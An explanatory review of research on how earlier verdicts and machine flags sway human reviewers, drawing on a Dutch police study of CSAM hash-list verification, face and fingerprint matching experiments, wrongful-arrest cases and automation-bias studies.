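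Seeing an earlier vote can also prevent mistakes. Reviewers sometimes press the wrong key, and a colleague's verdict may prompt them to look again. The colleague may also know something that the picture doesn't show. To separate good influence from bad, researchers would need files whose status they knew from another source, such as photographs of people with documented ages. In the Dutch experiment, the only "ground truth" was agreement between all three votes, which is how the police decide what enters their database. Reviewers who follow each other will agree more often, whether or not they are right. Rottier and colleagues warn that this "follow the leader" behaviour may explain part of the rise.

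Other features of the design also limit how far the results apply to a company's review queue. The study had only two reviewers, and they may have differed in how easily a colleague could sway them. Both did the blind phase first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison. They had to open a tab to see the votes, and at least one seems to have relied on it mainly when in doubt. Software that shows a verdict next to every picture might influence reviewers more.

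The earlier verdicts also came from a fellow police officer. A machine's match might influence reviewers more or less than a colleague's verdict does, and experiments on face and fingerprint matching provide better evidence on this. Police reviewers also expect to defend their decisions under oath, unlike most company moderators.

### What experts disagree about

After the experiment, the two reviewers spent two hours going through 49 files on which votes had differed. Their explanations suggest that few of the disagreements were slips.

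The most common reason, which came up 22 times, was that one reviewer had recognised a series. Under a Dutch Supreme Court ruling, police can treat a whole set of related pictures as CSAM if some are unmistakably sexual, even if others look harmless. One reviewer said of a harmless-looking picture, "On its own, this image is not punishable," but added that it belonged to a known series. A reviewer who didn't recognise the series would reasonably choose Other.

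The best argument for showing reviewers an earlier verdict is that it can pass on knowledge they can't get from the picture itself. But it can also make mistakes harder to spot. If some harmless-looking pictures are on a hash list for good reason, a reviewer who sees a flagged picture of a child in a paddling pool can't treat its innocent appearance as proof of a mistake. An analyst may have recognised the series it came from, or may have got it wrong, and a bare match doesn't show which.

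Age came up 20 times. The reviewers relied on cues such as teeth and skin, and found age harder to judge when the resolution was poor or the person appeared Asian. In *The challenges of identifying and classifying child sexual exploitation material*, Kloess, Woodhams and Hamilton-Giachritsis (2021) measured how much age estimates differ by giving 100 images from closed cases to five British police analysts who classify this material daily. For a typical image, the highest and lowest estimates were four to five years apart. Across the same images, one analyst's estimates averaged 4 years old and another's nearly 8.

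The five analysts agreed almost perfectly on severity, with a kappa of 0.91 across the three British categories of illegal image. But all five put every image they classified into one of those categories, so the test shows how consistently they grade abuse and provides little evidence of how well they recognise an innocent picture.

A four-year gap between two age estimates matters legally if they are 16 and 20, but not if they are 4 and 8. Kloess and colleagues describe a 2009 study in which Cattaneo and others showed pictures of sexually mature women from authorised pornographic websites to pathologists, paediatricians, gynaecologists and lay people. All the women were adults, so anyone who answered wrongly mistook legal pornography for child abuse. Both groups did poorly, and the medical experts did no better than the lay people.

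People estimate age more accurately from ordinary photographs of younger children. *The Dartmouth Database of Children's Faces* reports age estimates for 80 children between 6 and 16. The average estimate for a child was off by 1.36 years, and by a little over 3 years at worst. Averaging cancels out some individual errors, so a single reviewer would presumably do worse. The estimates were also about seven months too low overall. If that tendency continued past 18, reviewers would be more likely to mistake young-looking adults for minors, but a database of children can't test that. Some countries also distinguish between younger and older children. In Germany, analysts have to separate children under 14 from older ones, according to *Diagnostic Features for Human Categorisation of Adult and Child Faces*.

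The Dutch reviewers mentioned pose, framing and intent 17 times. One reviewer might think a picture drew attention to a girl's underwear, while the other saw a child sitting awkwardly. They pointed out that a parent's playful snapshot need not be sexual, and that a naked girl might be at a nudist campsite. In a few cases, a caption made an otherwise neutral picture sexual, and the reviewers weren't sure whether text inside an image counted in law.

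A police interviewee in Rottier's thesis gave an example very similar to the paddling pool one. He saw nothing erotic in a child sitting in the bath with a pacifier, but said some of his colleagues would. He added that without triple verification, such a picture "goes into the database".

Reviewers also disagreed about the same kinds of picture in an earlier British study, *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Kloess, Woodhams and colleagues, 2017). One experienced image analyst and four police employees who did not do this work at the time independently classified images from a single closed case. Each pair of reviewers had between 1,212 and 2,233 images in common and agreed on 87% to 95% of them, but kappa ranged from only 0.39 to 0.73.

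Most of those images were not indecent and were apparently easy to dismiss. When at least one member of a pair judged an image indecent, both did so only 30% to 60% of the time. Most of the Dutch files were illegal, and reviewers often disagreed about which ones belonged in Other. In the blind phase, both reviewers chose Other for 47% of the files that at least one of them had put there. In each study, the high overall agreement comes from the large group of easy cases, and the experts often disagree about the rest.

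The British coders found beach pictures hard to judge when they couldn't tell who had taken them. They also said it was difficult not knowing how a picture's owner was related to the people in it. This is a reason to show reviewers some context about the account, though not necessarily an earlier verdict.

The reviewers also used different thresholds, and didn't always apply them consistently. One felt she was doing children "a disservice" if she left out borderline images, and thought she might have classified some of them differently on another day. The Dutch reviewers said they tended to choose Other when they couldn't be certain of someone's age, which protects innocent users better.

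### Two votes or three, hidden or visible

Many people in this field regard triple verification, in which three people must each judge an item illegal before its hash goes on a list, as the gold standard. Rottier and colleagues found that practice varies a good deal. They describe five unnamed organisations that run hash databases, one of which, Organisation B, deals with harmful content more generally. NCMEC did not respond to an invitation to take part.

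| Organisation | Votes needed | Can reviewers see earlier votes? | Hashes in database |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three that match | No, only how many there are | 2 to 10 million |
| B | No set number; members add hashes directly | Unknown | 2 to 10 million |
| C | Three | Yes | Under 500,000 |
| D | One, two, three or more, depending on the image | In some workflows | 2 to 10 million |
| E | Two, formerly three | Yes | Over 10 million |

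Only A clearly hides the content of earlier votes throughout. D tells its reviewers to judge independently, but its software groups related images and shows their history, so a reviewer can often infer what colleagues thought. At C, reviewers can see how many votes an image has, and they cast the last one on a separate screen. If images reach that screen only after two approvals, the last reviewer knows the earlier verdicts. The phrase "three independent reviewers" can therefore describe three people who each looked at the image, even if the second and third knew what answer to expect.

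Even A's system is less strict than requiring the first three reviewers to agree. When its reviewers disagree, the image stays in a queue and may receive more votes until three match. Suppose each reviewer has an independent 30% chance of calling a certain bath photograph CSAM, and otherwise chooses Other. The chance that the first three all call it CSAM is 2.7%. But if reviewers keep voting until one of the two categories has three votes, the chance that CSAM reaches three first is about 16%.

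Rottier and colleagues are wrong to present the 8.4% of files with some dissent as disagreement that a third reviewer brought to light, and to treat it in their discussion as a false positive rate. A disagreement doesn't show who was wrong, and some of these files may have been CSAM that one reviewer missed.

Double verification would have exposed most of the disagreements without a third vote. In the 76 files where A and B both departed from the original verdict, the second voter had already disagreed with the first. The third voter could have been the first to disagree only in the other 40 files, or 2.9%. That is an upper limit for a third reviewer who could see two matching verdicts. A blind reviewer might well have dissented more often, but the researchers couldn't check because the police system didn't give them access to the first vote in the blind phase.

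Organisation E dropped its third vote after an internal evaluation found that it added little. Of the 14 interviewees, seven favoured double verification and seven triple. All of them spoke of the psychological strain of the work, which every extra vote increases. One hotline manager called triple verification a "massive waste of time and reviewers", while a police interviewee preferred a smaller, more accurate database to a larger, unreliable one. An image waiting for its third vote can also keep circulating undetected.

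Volume also affects how reliable a vote is. One of the Dutch reviewers mentioned reviewing 120,000 images the day before. Over an eight-hour day, that is more than four a second, which leaves no time to weigh a doubtful picture. Reviewers must be most tempted to follow an earlier verdict when they work at that speed.

### A wrong entry spreads

If an organisation lists a family's bath photograph by mistake, every company that uses the list will start looking for it. Rottier and colleagues call this a "data cascade", an early error in data that causes further damage later. One wrong decision may also add several entries to the list, because the Dutch software applies a reviewer's verdict to a group of near-identical files.

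The number of people this error harms depends on how widely the picture has been shared. A private photograph may exist only on the phones of the parents and a few relatives, so the error would harm one family, possibly on several services at once. An error about a widely shared picture of a young-looking adult could affect thousands of people.

The hotline manager who opposed triple verification expected users of the database to report errors, saying they "will get back to us" when something looks wrong. This works only if somebody looks at the files, and under the procedure in the Brillhart case, Google's staff don't look again at files that match. A reviewer who does look may assume that the analysts recognised a series. Organisation B lets members dispute an entry and ask for another review, but a member has to notice the mistake first, and the correction has to reach every company that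 has copied the hash.

The number of people who review a hash should depend on what can happen after a match. Rottier and colleagues recommend blind triple review for material that may be used in a criminal investigation, and think two reviews are usually enough for hashes that platforms use to remove content. But American companies must report apparent CSAM as well as remove it, so a hash that two people approved for takedown can lead to a family's name reaching the police.

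## What do experiments with face and fingerprint matches show?

Researchers who study face and fingerprint matching can count mistakes, which was not possible in the Dutch police experiment. They know whose face or finger is in each picture, so they can deliberately mislabel a pair and count how many people accept the label. These studies also resemble content review more closely than any other controlled research, because software searches a database and proposes a match, and a person confirms or rejects it.

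### A label moves the bar

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 paid volunteers in Maryland a paper booklet with twelve difficult pairs of faces. Half of the pairs showed the same person. The volunteers rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from certain that the faces belonged to different people to certain that they belonged to the same person. A control group saw only the faces. For everyone else, each pair also had a label, "same person" or "different people". One group was told that the labels came from a computer, and another that they came from a human. Each pair was labeled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels contained no information about the truth. The researchers excluded 33 people who failed on two easy pairs of celebrities.

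Without a label, volunteers wrongly accepted 19% of the pairs that showed different people. A "same" label raised this to 25%, and a "different" label lowered it to 17%. The comparison between "same" and no label matters most for content review, because having no label corresponds to blind review. Those two results come from different groups of people, and the true rise could be anything from about 1 to 11 percentage points. If the rise was 6 points, ordinary error caused about three times as many wrongful acceptances as the label did.

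In this experiment, a computer's verdict influenced people about as much as another person's, a comparison the Dutch experiment had left unresolved. Switching the label from "different" to "same" raised wrongful acceptances by 8.7 points when the label came from a computer and by 8.3 points when it came from a human. Yet 18% of the volunteers asked about other people did not trust them to identify someone, compared with 8% of those asked about computers. Changing "the system matched this" to "an analyst confirmed this" on a review screen would therefore probably not reduce the label's influence on reviewers.

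Howard and colleagues were following up a British study, Fysh and Bindemann's *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018). It reported three experiments, each with 30 students who judged 210 pairs of faces. Each pair came with a label of "same", "different" or "unresolved". The labels were right for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the rest. Fysh and Bindemann told students to ignore the labels in the first experiment, and to check each pair carefully in the second because some labels were wrong.

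| Experiment | Label | Different people, wrongly accepted | Same person, correctly accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howard and colleagues | None | 19% | 70% | 1.39 |
| | "Different" | 17% | 66% | 1.38 |
| | "Same" | 25% | 72% | 1.24 |
| Fysh and Bindemann, told to ignore labels | "Unresolved" | 37% | 76% | 1.04 |
| | "Different" | 31% | 72% | 1.08 |
| | "Same" | 39% | 81% | 1.16 |
| Fysh and Bindemann, told to check labels | "Unresolved" | 31% | 74% | 1.14 |
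| | "Different" | 30% | 66% | 0.94 |
| | "Same" | 52% | 85% | 0.99 |

The last column gives d′, the signal detection measure of how well people tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. For the British students it is a rough calculation from group averages. A "same" label made people accept more pairs, both matching and non-matching, but d′ varied little with the label. This suggests that the label mainly affected how readily people answered "same" and did not make them much worse at telling faces apart. Fysh and Bindemann's results had raised the possibility that labels draw attention away from the faces, which would have reduced discrimination. Howard and colleagues found no clear sign of this, since d′ in their study was slightly lower under a "same" label but well within the margin of error.

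Telling students to ignore the label did not entirely work, even though a changed standard for accepting a match should be easier to correct than careless looking. They were still more accurate when the label was right than when it was wrong. The instruction may have helped, since a wrong "same" label added only 2 points to wrongful acceptances, compared with 21 points in the second experiment. But each student saw just three such labels, so the difference between the experiments is uncertain.

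### Learning to trust the label

In the third experiment, no label was wrong for the first two-thirds of the trials, and for the first third the software also showed students whether each answer was correct. When wrong labels then appeared, accuracy on pairs of different people was 39 points lower with a wrong label than with a right one. Each student saw only one such pair with a wrong label, so this figure is based on 30 answers. The students also accepted as matches about 60% of the pairs of different people labelled "unresolved", roughly twice the rate in the second experiment. The feedback had shown them that nearly all the pairs matched, and they seem to have become more willing to accept a match even when the label didn't indicate one. A reviewer who has confirmed hundreds of correct flags in a row may do the same.

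Much of this deference was reasonable. Because 195 of the 210 pairs really did match, a "same" label in the first two experiments was right 39 times out of 40. A "different" label was wrong 13 times out of 16, although the software's overall error rate was the same for matching and non-matching pairs. At a passport gate, a "different" label suggests that the traveller is using someone else's passport. Students checking the labels rejected 34% of genuine pairs marked "different", compared with 26% of those marked "unresolved". They gave weight to a warning that was usually false, as a content reviewer might when illegal pictures are rare and most flags are wrong.

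Later studies have repeated the basic finding. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022) found a stronger effect when masks hid part of the face. It also pointed out that people can easily correct a machine that misses a match because of a mask or a poor photograph, but have more trouble when it wrongly matches two people who look alike. Studies that report only overall accuracy can hide this difference, which matters because an innocent user depends on the reviewer catching false matches.

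*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) found that participants under more time pressure did not accept more of the simulated system's errors. But wrong advice reduced their accuracy at every speed, and on average they did worse with the system's help than the system did alone. They failed to correct its rare errors and overturned some of its correct answers. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) also found that people were the weaker part of the team. A company therefore can't conclude from a high overturn rate that its reviewers are overturning the mistaken flags.

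### Look-alikes chosen by a machine

Because volunteers and students might be bad at the job, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people who do it for a living in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. They recruited 24 Australian passport officers who routinely check computer-generated matches, 7 specialist facial examiners and 48 untrained people. In each trial, participants saw a passport applicant's photograph above eight candidates that commercial software had picked from more than a million passport pictures. Half of the lists included an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick the match or say there was none.

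The passport officers were right 48.1% of the time and the untrained people 47.6%. Years of service made no measurable difference. The specialist examiners were right 69.1% of the time. They were about as willing as everyone else to declare a match, so they were better at telling faces apart. They chose fewer wrong faces, which helps protect innocent people, without missing more right ones. But there were only seven of them, and the study can't show whether training made them better or whether people with a talent for faces tend to get the job.

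This study shows how hard the task becomes when software picks the wrong candidates for their resemblance to the right one. It doesn't measure whether the machine's suggestion swayed anyone, because every participant saw a machine's list. In an older experiment with ten faces, in which people had chosen the alternatives from a much smaller collection, participants were wrong about 30% of the time. The passport photographs were often taken years apart, which made true matches harder to spot. But White and colleagues argue that ageing can't explain the mistakes on lists without a true match, and that a search of a million faces finds better look-alikes. A content reviewer faces the same problem with the image of the toddler in the paddling pool.

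### The top of the list

Fingerprint software also gives examiners a list of possible matches, normally with the most likely first. In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) gave 23 examiners a total of 3,680 lists (55,200 comparisons) as part of their normal casework. The researchers moved the true match to the top, the bottom or somewhere in between, and left it out of some lists. Examiners were more likely to wrongly identify a print as the match when it was near the top, even if the true match was further down. The true match's position also affected how often they wrongly excluded it or called it inconclusive.

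Two explanations fit this pattern. Examiners may have accepted weaker evidence for prints near the top of the list, where the software usually puts the right answer, or they may have looked less carefully at the rest. An earlier report on the experiment, *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011), found that position mattered especially when examiners spent less time on a comparison, which suggests that a lack of attention played some part. It also found that the software's numerical scores had no effect.

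Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, found something similar for faces. They showed 149 people a picture of a criminal and three candidates, none of whom was the culprit, and randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants thought the candidate with the highest score looked most like the culprit. But those who picked someone split almost evenly among the candidates scored 98 (34.5%), 90 (31.8%) and 84 (33.6%).

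In a second task, the researchers replaced the scores with a line of biography, again assigned at random. Of the people who accused someone, 51% chose the candidate with a record of similar crimes, 26% the one who had supposedly been in prison at the time, and 23% the one with a military record. These results don't quite show that a content reviewer should worry more about a user's past violations than about the machine's score. The two tasks used different faces, and even the lowest score was 84, so the software appeared to rate every candidate as a likely match. The experiment also contained no true matches, so it can't show whether people were accusing on weaker evidence or were worse at telling true matches from false ones.

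### Examiners who caught the mistakes

Some professional examiners reject a colleague's wrong answer. For the *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*, Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff (2014) tested 109 American fingerprint examiners, who made 42 wrong identifications in the first rounds. The researchers then sent such errors to other examiners to verify. When the verifiers knew of one earlier identification, they confirmed none of 15 errors. When they saw two earlier conclusions, they confirmed 3 of 85 (3.5%).

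These figures are far below those for students looking at faces, and they are the best evidence here that a second look can work even when it isn't blind. They don't show that seeing two earlier verdicts instead of one does any harm. If the true rate were 3.5% in both conditions, verifiers would still confirm none of 15 more than half the time. Verifiers who saw two conclusions also confirmed fewer correct identifications, 73% instead of 94%. This is the opposite of rubber-stamping, though the two conditions used different prints.

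Some of the mistakes may have been easy to catch. Pacheco and colleagues thought many of the 42 were clerical errors, and in 39 of them the right person's prints were among those provided. A verifier will spot a wrong entry on a form more easily than a convincing look-alike. The examiners also knew they were being tested, and every verifier knew of an earlier conclusion, so there is no blind group for comparison.

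A newer study, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions* (2025), tested 156 examiners using look-alikes from the FBI's current search system. They made wrong identifications in 0.2% of comparisons between prints from different people, or around 20 mistakes, most of them by one examiner. No two examiners made the same wrong identification, although each pair of prints received about 47 responses on average. If certain pairs had been convincing enough to fool everyone, several examiners should have made the same mistake.

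For these examiners, a second independent check would have removed nearly all the wrong identifications. The study doesn't show what would have happened if the second examiner had seen the first one's answer. The examiners could also decline to decide, and did so on 30% of the pairs from different people, calling the comparison inconclusive or the print unusable. A review tool that offers only "confirm" and "reject" would force reviewers to decide these cases. OSAC's *Effects of contextual information during friction ridge examinations* (2025), from a body that develops American forensic standards, still calls for more research on how case information affects fingerprint examiners.

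### Four examiners and one wrong fingerprint

After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, the FBI searched its database for a match to a fingerprint from the investigation. One of the candidate prints belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) describes how an FBI examiner identified the print as Mayfield's. A second FBI examiner, a unit chief, and a court-appointed outside examiner agreed. All three knew of the earlier identification.

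They were all wrong. Agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May and held him for two weeks as a material witness, until Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man (Ryan, 2006, *FBI Problems Led to Wrongful Terror Arrest*). The FBI then withdrew its identification and, as the Office of the Inspector General notes, formally apologised to Mayfield and his family.

Four examiners would be very unlikely to make errors on the same print independently, but two things could have linked their errors. The later examiners knew the conclusion they were checking, and all four were comparing unusually similar prints. Forensic Resources highlights the Inspector General's warning that searching an enormous database brings an "elevated danger of encountering a close non-match". Any of the later examiners might have made the same mistake without knowing Green's conclusion.

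Green made the first mistaken identification without a colleague's verdict to influence him. The Office of the Inspector General established that he knew nothing about Mayfield except an FBI number and which finger the print came from, so Mayfield's biography can't have prompted the error either. A panel of experts blamed the power of the computer match and the pressure of a high-profile case, which the Office reports had created a mind-set. The panel also found that Green had not fully analysed the crime-scene print before searching the database, which led him to disregard important differences between it and Mayfield's.

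### A witness who picked the machine's choice

A false match can also mislead someone who doesn't know about it. The *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) makes this argument about the arrest of Robert Dillon in Florida. The account below comes from the complaint, and the court has not yet tested it.

In November 2023 a man tried to lure a girl under twelve out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. An officer photographed the security footage on a computer screen, and another agency ran the pictures through face-recognition software. A sergeant reported that Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, was a "93% match on facial features." The complaint points out that such a score is the software's measure of how similar two pictures are, not a 93% probability that they show the same person.

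Police then put Dillon's photograph among five others and showed them to the restaurant's manager. She had seen the suspect before and called him a regular customer. She said she was "100%" sure that Dillon was the man. Police arrested him in August 2024, and he spent a night in jail before posting bond. Prosecutors dropped the charges in October.

According to the complaint, the manager's choice only repeated the software's mistake. Officers fill such an array with photographs of people who resemble the suspect, in this case Dillon. The software had matched Dillon to the man on camera because the two looked alike. He was therefore likely to look more like the culprit than anyone else in the array did, and an honest witness with an imperfect memory would tend to pick him.

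A hypothetical example illustrates how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose the witness picks the real culprit 80% of the time when his photograph is in the array. If an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the other five people, the witness might pick him 10% of the time, so choosing the suspect multiplies the odds of guilt by 8. If the innocent suspect closely resembles the culprit and the witness would pick him 60% of the time, the same choice multiplies the odds by only 1.3. The complaint's claim that the choice adds nothing is therefore slightly too strong, but an officer who treated the choice as independent confirmation would badly overestimate its value as evidence.

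According to the complaint, the officer had evidence that didn't depend on Dillon's face. Licence-plate readers had not recorded either of his vehicles in the county on the day of the incident or the days on either side. Dillon had also told the officer that he had never visited the city and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The officer allegedly left all of this out of the warrant application, which cited the 93% match and the manager's choice. The department's policy required officers to make their own identification and not rely solely on the software. A photo array built around the software's match could appear to satisfy that policy.

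As the Dillon case illustrates, hiding the flag from a content reviewer doesn't make the second look fully independent, because the machine has already selected what the reviewer sees. Evidence from outside the picture, such as a doctor's request for a medical photograph, can do more to expose the mistake than another person looking at the same image.

### From two pictures to one

The percentages from these experiments don't apply to content review, because Howard and colleagues deliberately chose difficult faces and their volunteers faced no consequences for a wrong answer. But a flag, whether from software or a colleague, probably also makes content reviewers more willing to call a picture illegal.

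The tasks also differ. A fingerprint examiner compares two prints and can point to a detail that appears in only one, while a content reviewer usually has one picture to compare with a legal category. The Dutch reviewers' disputes over pose and intent had no factual answer, unlike the question of whether a finger left a print. Stewart and Kukucka cite earlier research in which irrelevant information influenced examiners more when fingerprints were difficult, bite marks distorted or polygraph charts inconclusive. If the same is true of content review, a flag will have the most influence on the pictures that are hardest to judge, such as a child in the bath or a young-looking adult.

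A face search returns the most similar faces it can find, so its mistakes are harder to spot than a chance match between the perceptual hashes of two unlike images, such as the nail and the snow ski. The experiments apply most directly to reviewers who can see the listed image beside the flagged one, and only to their judgment of whether the two images match, not of whether the listed image is illegal.

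In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim had examiners decide whether a single crime-scene print was good enough to use. The answer should depend only on that print. Yet examiners were more inclined to call it suitable when they saw it beside another person's print than when they saw it alone, even if its quality was very poor.

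## When do people defer to a machine's suggestion, and when do they resist it?

How strongly a flag sways a reviewer depends partly on how much work it takes to disagree. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this on a more mundane task than reviewing abuse imagery. They asked 2,784 US residents to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites the experiment, whose best-known result is easy to misread.

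Each participant saw ten tables of emissions, each with a suggested figure "according to the AI", and was asked whether the suggestion was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong. They scored participants on the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right.

| What differed between participants | Result on the last seven tables |
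|---|---|
| Anyone who rejected a suggestion had to type the right figure | Fewer rejections of wrong and of right suggestions; accuracy 68%, against 66% without the typing (p = 0.028) |
| The first three suggestions were all wrong instead of all right | No meaningful difference |
| The most accurate tenth earned a bonus of £0.75 on top of £1.95 | No meaningful difference |
| More favourable attitude to AI, measured a week earlier | More wrong suggestions accepted, lower accuracy |

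The extra typing made people accept more of the machine's errors, which the paper's summary emphasises, but it also made them reject fewer correct suggestions. The second effect was slightly larger, so accuracy rose by about one right answer for every seven participants. A regression that also accounted for participants' characteristics showed no change in accuracy. In signal detection terms, the typing made people less willing to disagree with the machine but had little effect on how well they told good figures from bad ones.

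An innocent user depends on the reviewer's willingness to disagree with the machine. If clearing a flag requires a written justification and confirming it takes one click, reviewers will probably clear fewer wrongful flags. Confirming a flag can also take more work than clearing it. In ROOST's Coop tool, a reviewer has to sort the items into categories before reporting suspected abuse, so a reviewer who wants to save effort might clear the flag instead.

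The effort of checking a machine's answer before deciding also matters. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes a trade-off in which people accept the answer when checking it takes more effort than it seems to be worth. On this view, a reviewer who has to search an account for the context of a bath photograph is more likely to accept the flag than one who can immediately see that the user sent it to a doctor.

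### Mistakes that need a rule to spot

Beck's participants rejected 82% of figures with a mistyped digit and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category, but 31% of those that were wrong only under the definitions printed on the screen. Whether a picture of a naked child counts as sexual also depends on the definition used, so a reviewer can look carefully and still miss the mistake.

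These failures may not be automation bias. In one table, participants needed to know a technical distinction in emissions accounting to see that the suggestion was right, and only 21% accepted it. People who don't understand a rule can reject correct suggestions as well as accept wrong ones. The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it shows what made people more or less ready to accept them, but not how much the suggestions misled anyone.

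### Sceptics and enthusiasts

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, attitude to AI was the strongest predictor of performance, although they show the size of the effect only in charts. Sceptics caught more of the machine's errors and rejected more of its correct suggestions. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, and fewer than half of the participants had taken the survey, so some other trait that goes with scepticism may explain the difference.

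The sceptics' higher accuracy also depended on how often the machine was wrong. Four of the seven suggestions were wrong, so somebody who rejected them all would have scored 57%, and somebody who accepted them all 43%. Suppose a sceptic accepts 20% of wrong suggestions and rejects 20% of right ones, while an enthusiast accepts 35% and rejects 10%. On the seven tables, the sceptic would make 1.4 mistakes on average and the enthusiast 1.7. If both reviewed 1,000 flags, of which 900 were correct, the sceptic would make 200 mistakes and the enthusiast 125. A company that picks its reviewers by overall accuracy would then choose the enthusiast, even though the enthusiast would wrongly confirm 35 innocent pictures and the sceptic 20.

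### Experts doing their own work

Most participants in such experiments have no stake in the answer. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) counted four studies that did not find automation bias and nine that did, though the nine include a duplicate, so there are actually eight. Many of the studies that found the bias recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, for tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did something close to their own work, the effect was much weaker or absent.

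Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that crowdworkers have little reason to check. This is plausible because they earn more by finishing quickly. Beck's bonus of 75 pence for the top tenth made no difference, which is slight evidence against this explanation, but that is a weak incentive compared with responsibility for a patient. Counting studies also gives a small study that found nothing the same weight as a large one that found something. The pattern is therefore some reason to expect trained reviewers to defer less than volunteers, but it doesn't show how much less.

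Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) found in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* that experts can defer to a machine even when they have the correct answers. The researchers gave 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with five answers, a list showing which answers were correct, and a score of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise that deserved 8 and others saw one that deserved 2, so the score was always wrong. Half read that a colleague had given the score, and half that an algorithm had.

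| Score shown | Label | Average distance of the teacher's own mark from the fair one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points too harsh | Colleague | 1.38 |
| 3 points too harsh | Algorithm | 1.58 |
| 3 points too generous | Colleague | 1.93 |
| 3 points too generous | Algorithm | 1.81 |

When a score was too harsh, teachers corrected a little over half of the error if it was attributed to a colleague, and a little under half if it was attributed to an algorithm. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the algorithm label left 0.30 points more error uncorrected, 22% more than the colleague label. The label made no significant difference when scores were too generous. A wrongful flag resembles an unfairly harsh score, so this is bad news for innocent users, although most of the uncorrected error was present with either label. Howard's volunteers, who judged faces, followed computers and people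 about equally.

Goulas and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to teachers' belief in the algorithm's ability, which doesn't fit their finding that teachers rated the algorithm as less able than a colleague. The effect appeared larger among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, though the margins of error for some of these groups overlap. Choosing technically confident people as reviewers may therefore not help.

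### Cadets, civilians and a doubtful figure

Training might reduce deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public aged 25 or younger who had been to university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

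When the AI was wrong on the easier aircraft, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. But the cadets had also identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public got 52%, which is close to chance, and people who are guessing have little to lose by taking advice. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores, but they can't say whether military training caused it.

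The cadets also responded to what they were told about the adviser's reliability. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained, and 4.6% of the time when it was described as still in testing. The public switched about equally often in both cases. The cadets' response is encouraging for content review, where an exact hash match and a classifier's guess deserve different amounts of trust. But the researchers had decided at random which advice was right, so the descriptions were unrelated to the advice's accuracy.

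Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of all trials, and conclude that distrust was much more common than automation bias. The figure almost certainly overstates distrust, because they count people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. Under the study's design, 236 cadets should have produced about 524 easy trials with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues count 516, so they can't have excluded the many trials in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice. A cadet who identified the aircraft, received matching advice and kept the answer was apparently recorded as rejecting it. If the figure really measured rejection, the cadets would have ignored more than four-fifths of the correct advice they received.

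### Better evidence of distrust

People sometimes reject a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the crew overrode the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. In Beck's experiment, most people rejected the correct figure when they didn't understand the accounting rule behind it. Beck and colleagues also cite research showing that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it still outperforms humans.

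Distrust can be sensible too. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, describe running a model to report toxic comments on a Reddit forum. The moderators asked them to shut it down because it flagged too many harmless comments. These moderators could see the comments and had no reason to keep a bad tool. A reviewer whose employer chose the tool can't switch it off, and may see too few obvious mistakes to doubt it.

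People's trust in a machine also does not reliably follow its accuracy. Lai and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied on a model more when the data was unlike its training data, although it performed worse on such data. An innocent family photograph may be this kind of data for a classifier trained mainly on illegal images and public pictures.

Content reviewers who distrust the machine too much leave abuse images online and children unprotected, while those who defer to it too much expose innocent users to a report. Evidence that people ignore good advice therefore doesn't show that reviewers will clear someone whose photograph the machine has wrongly flagged.

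### What happens when moderators see the machine's answer?

Few experiments deal with moderation itself. In Li, Tu and colleagues' *Power Echoes* (2026), 50 participants judged real disputes between customers and businesses on Dianping, a Chinese review platform. One group saw only the two sides' statements. The other also saw a suggestion labelled as AI, though the researchers had prepared it from real moderators' judgements.

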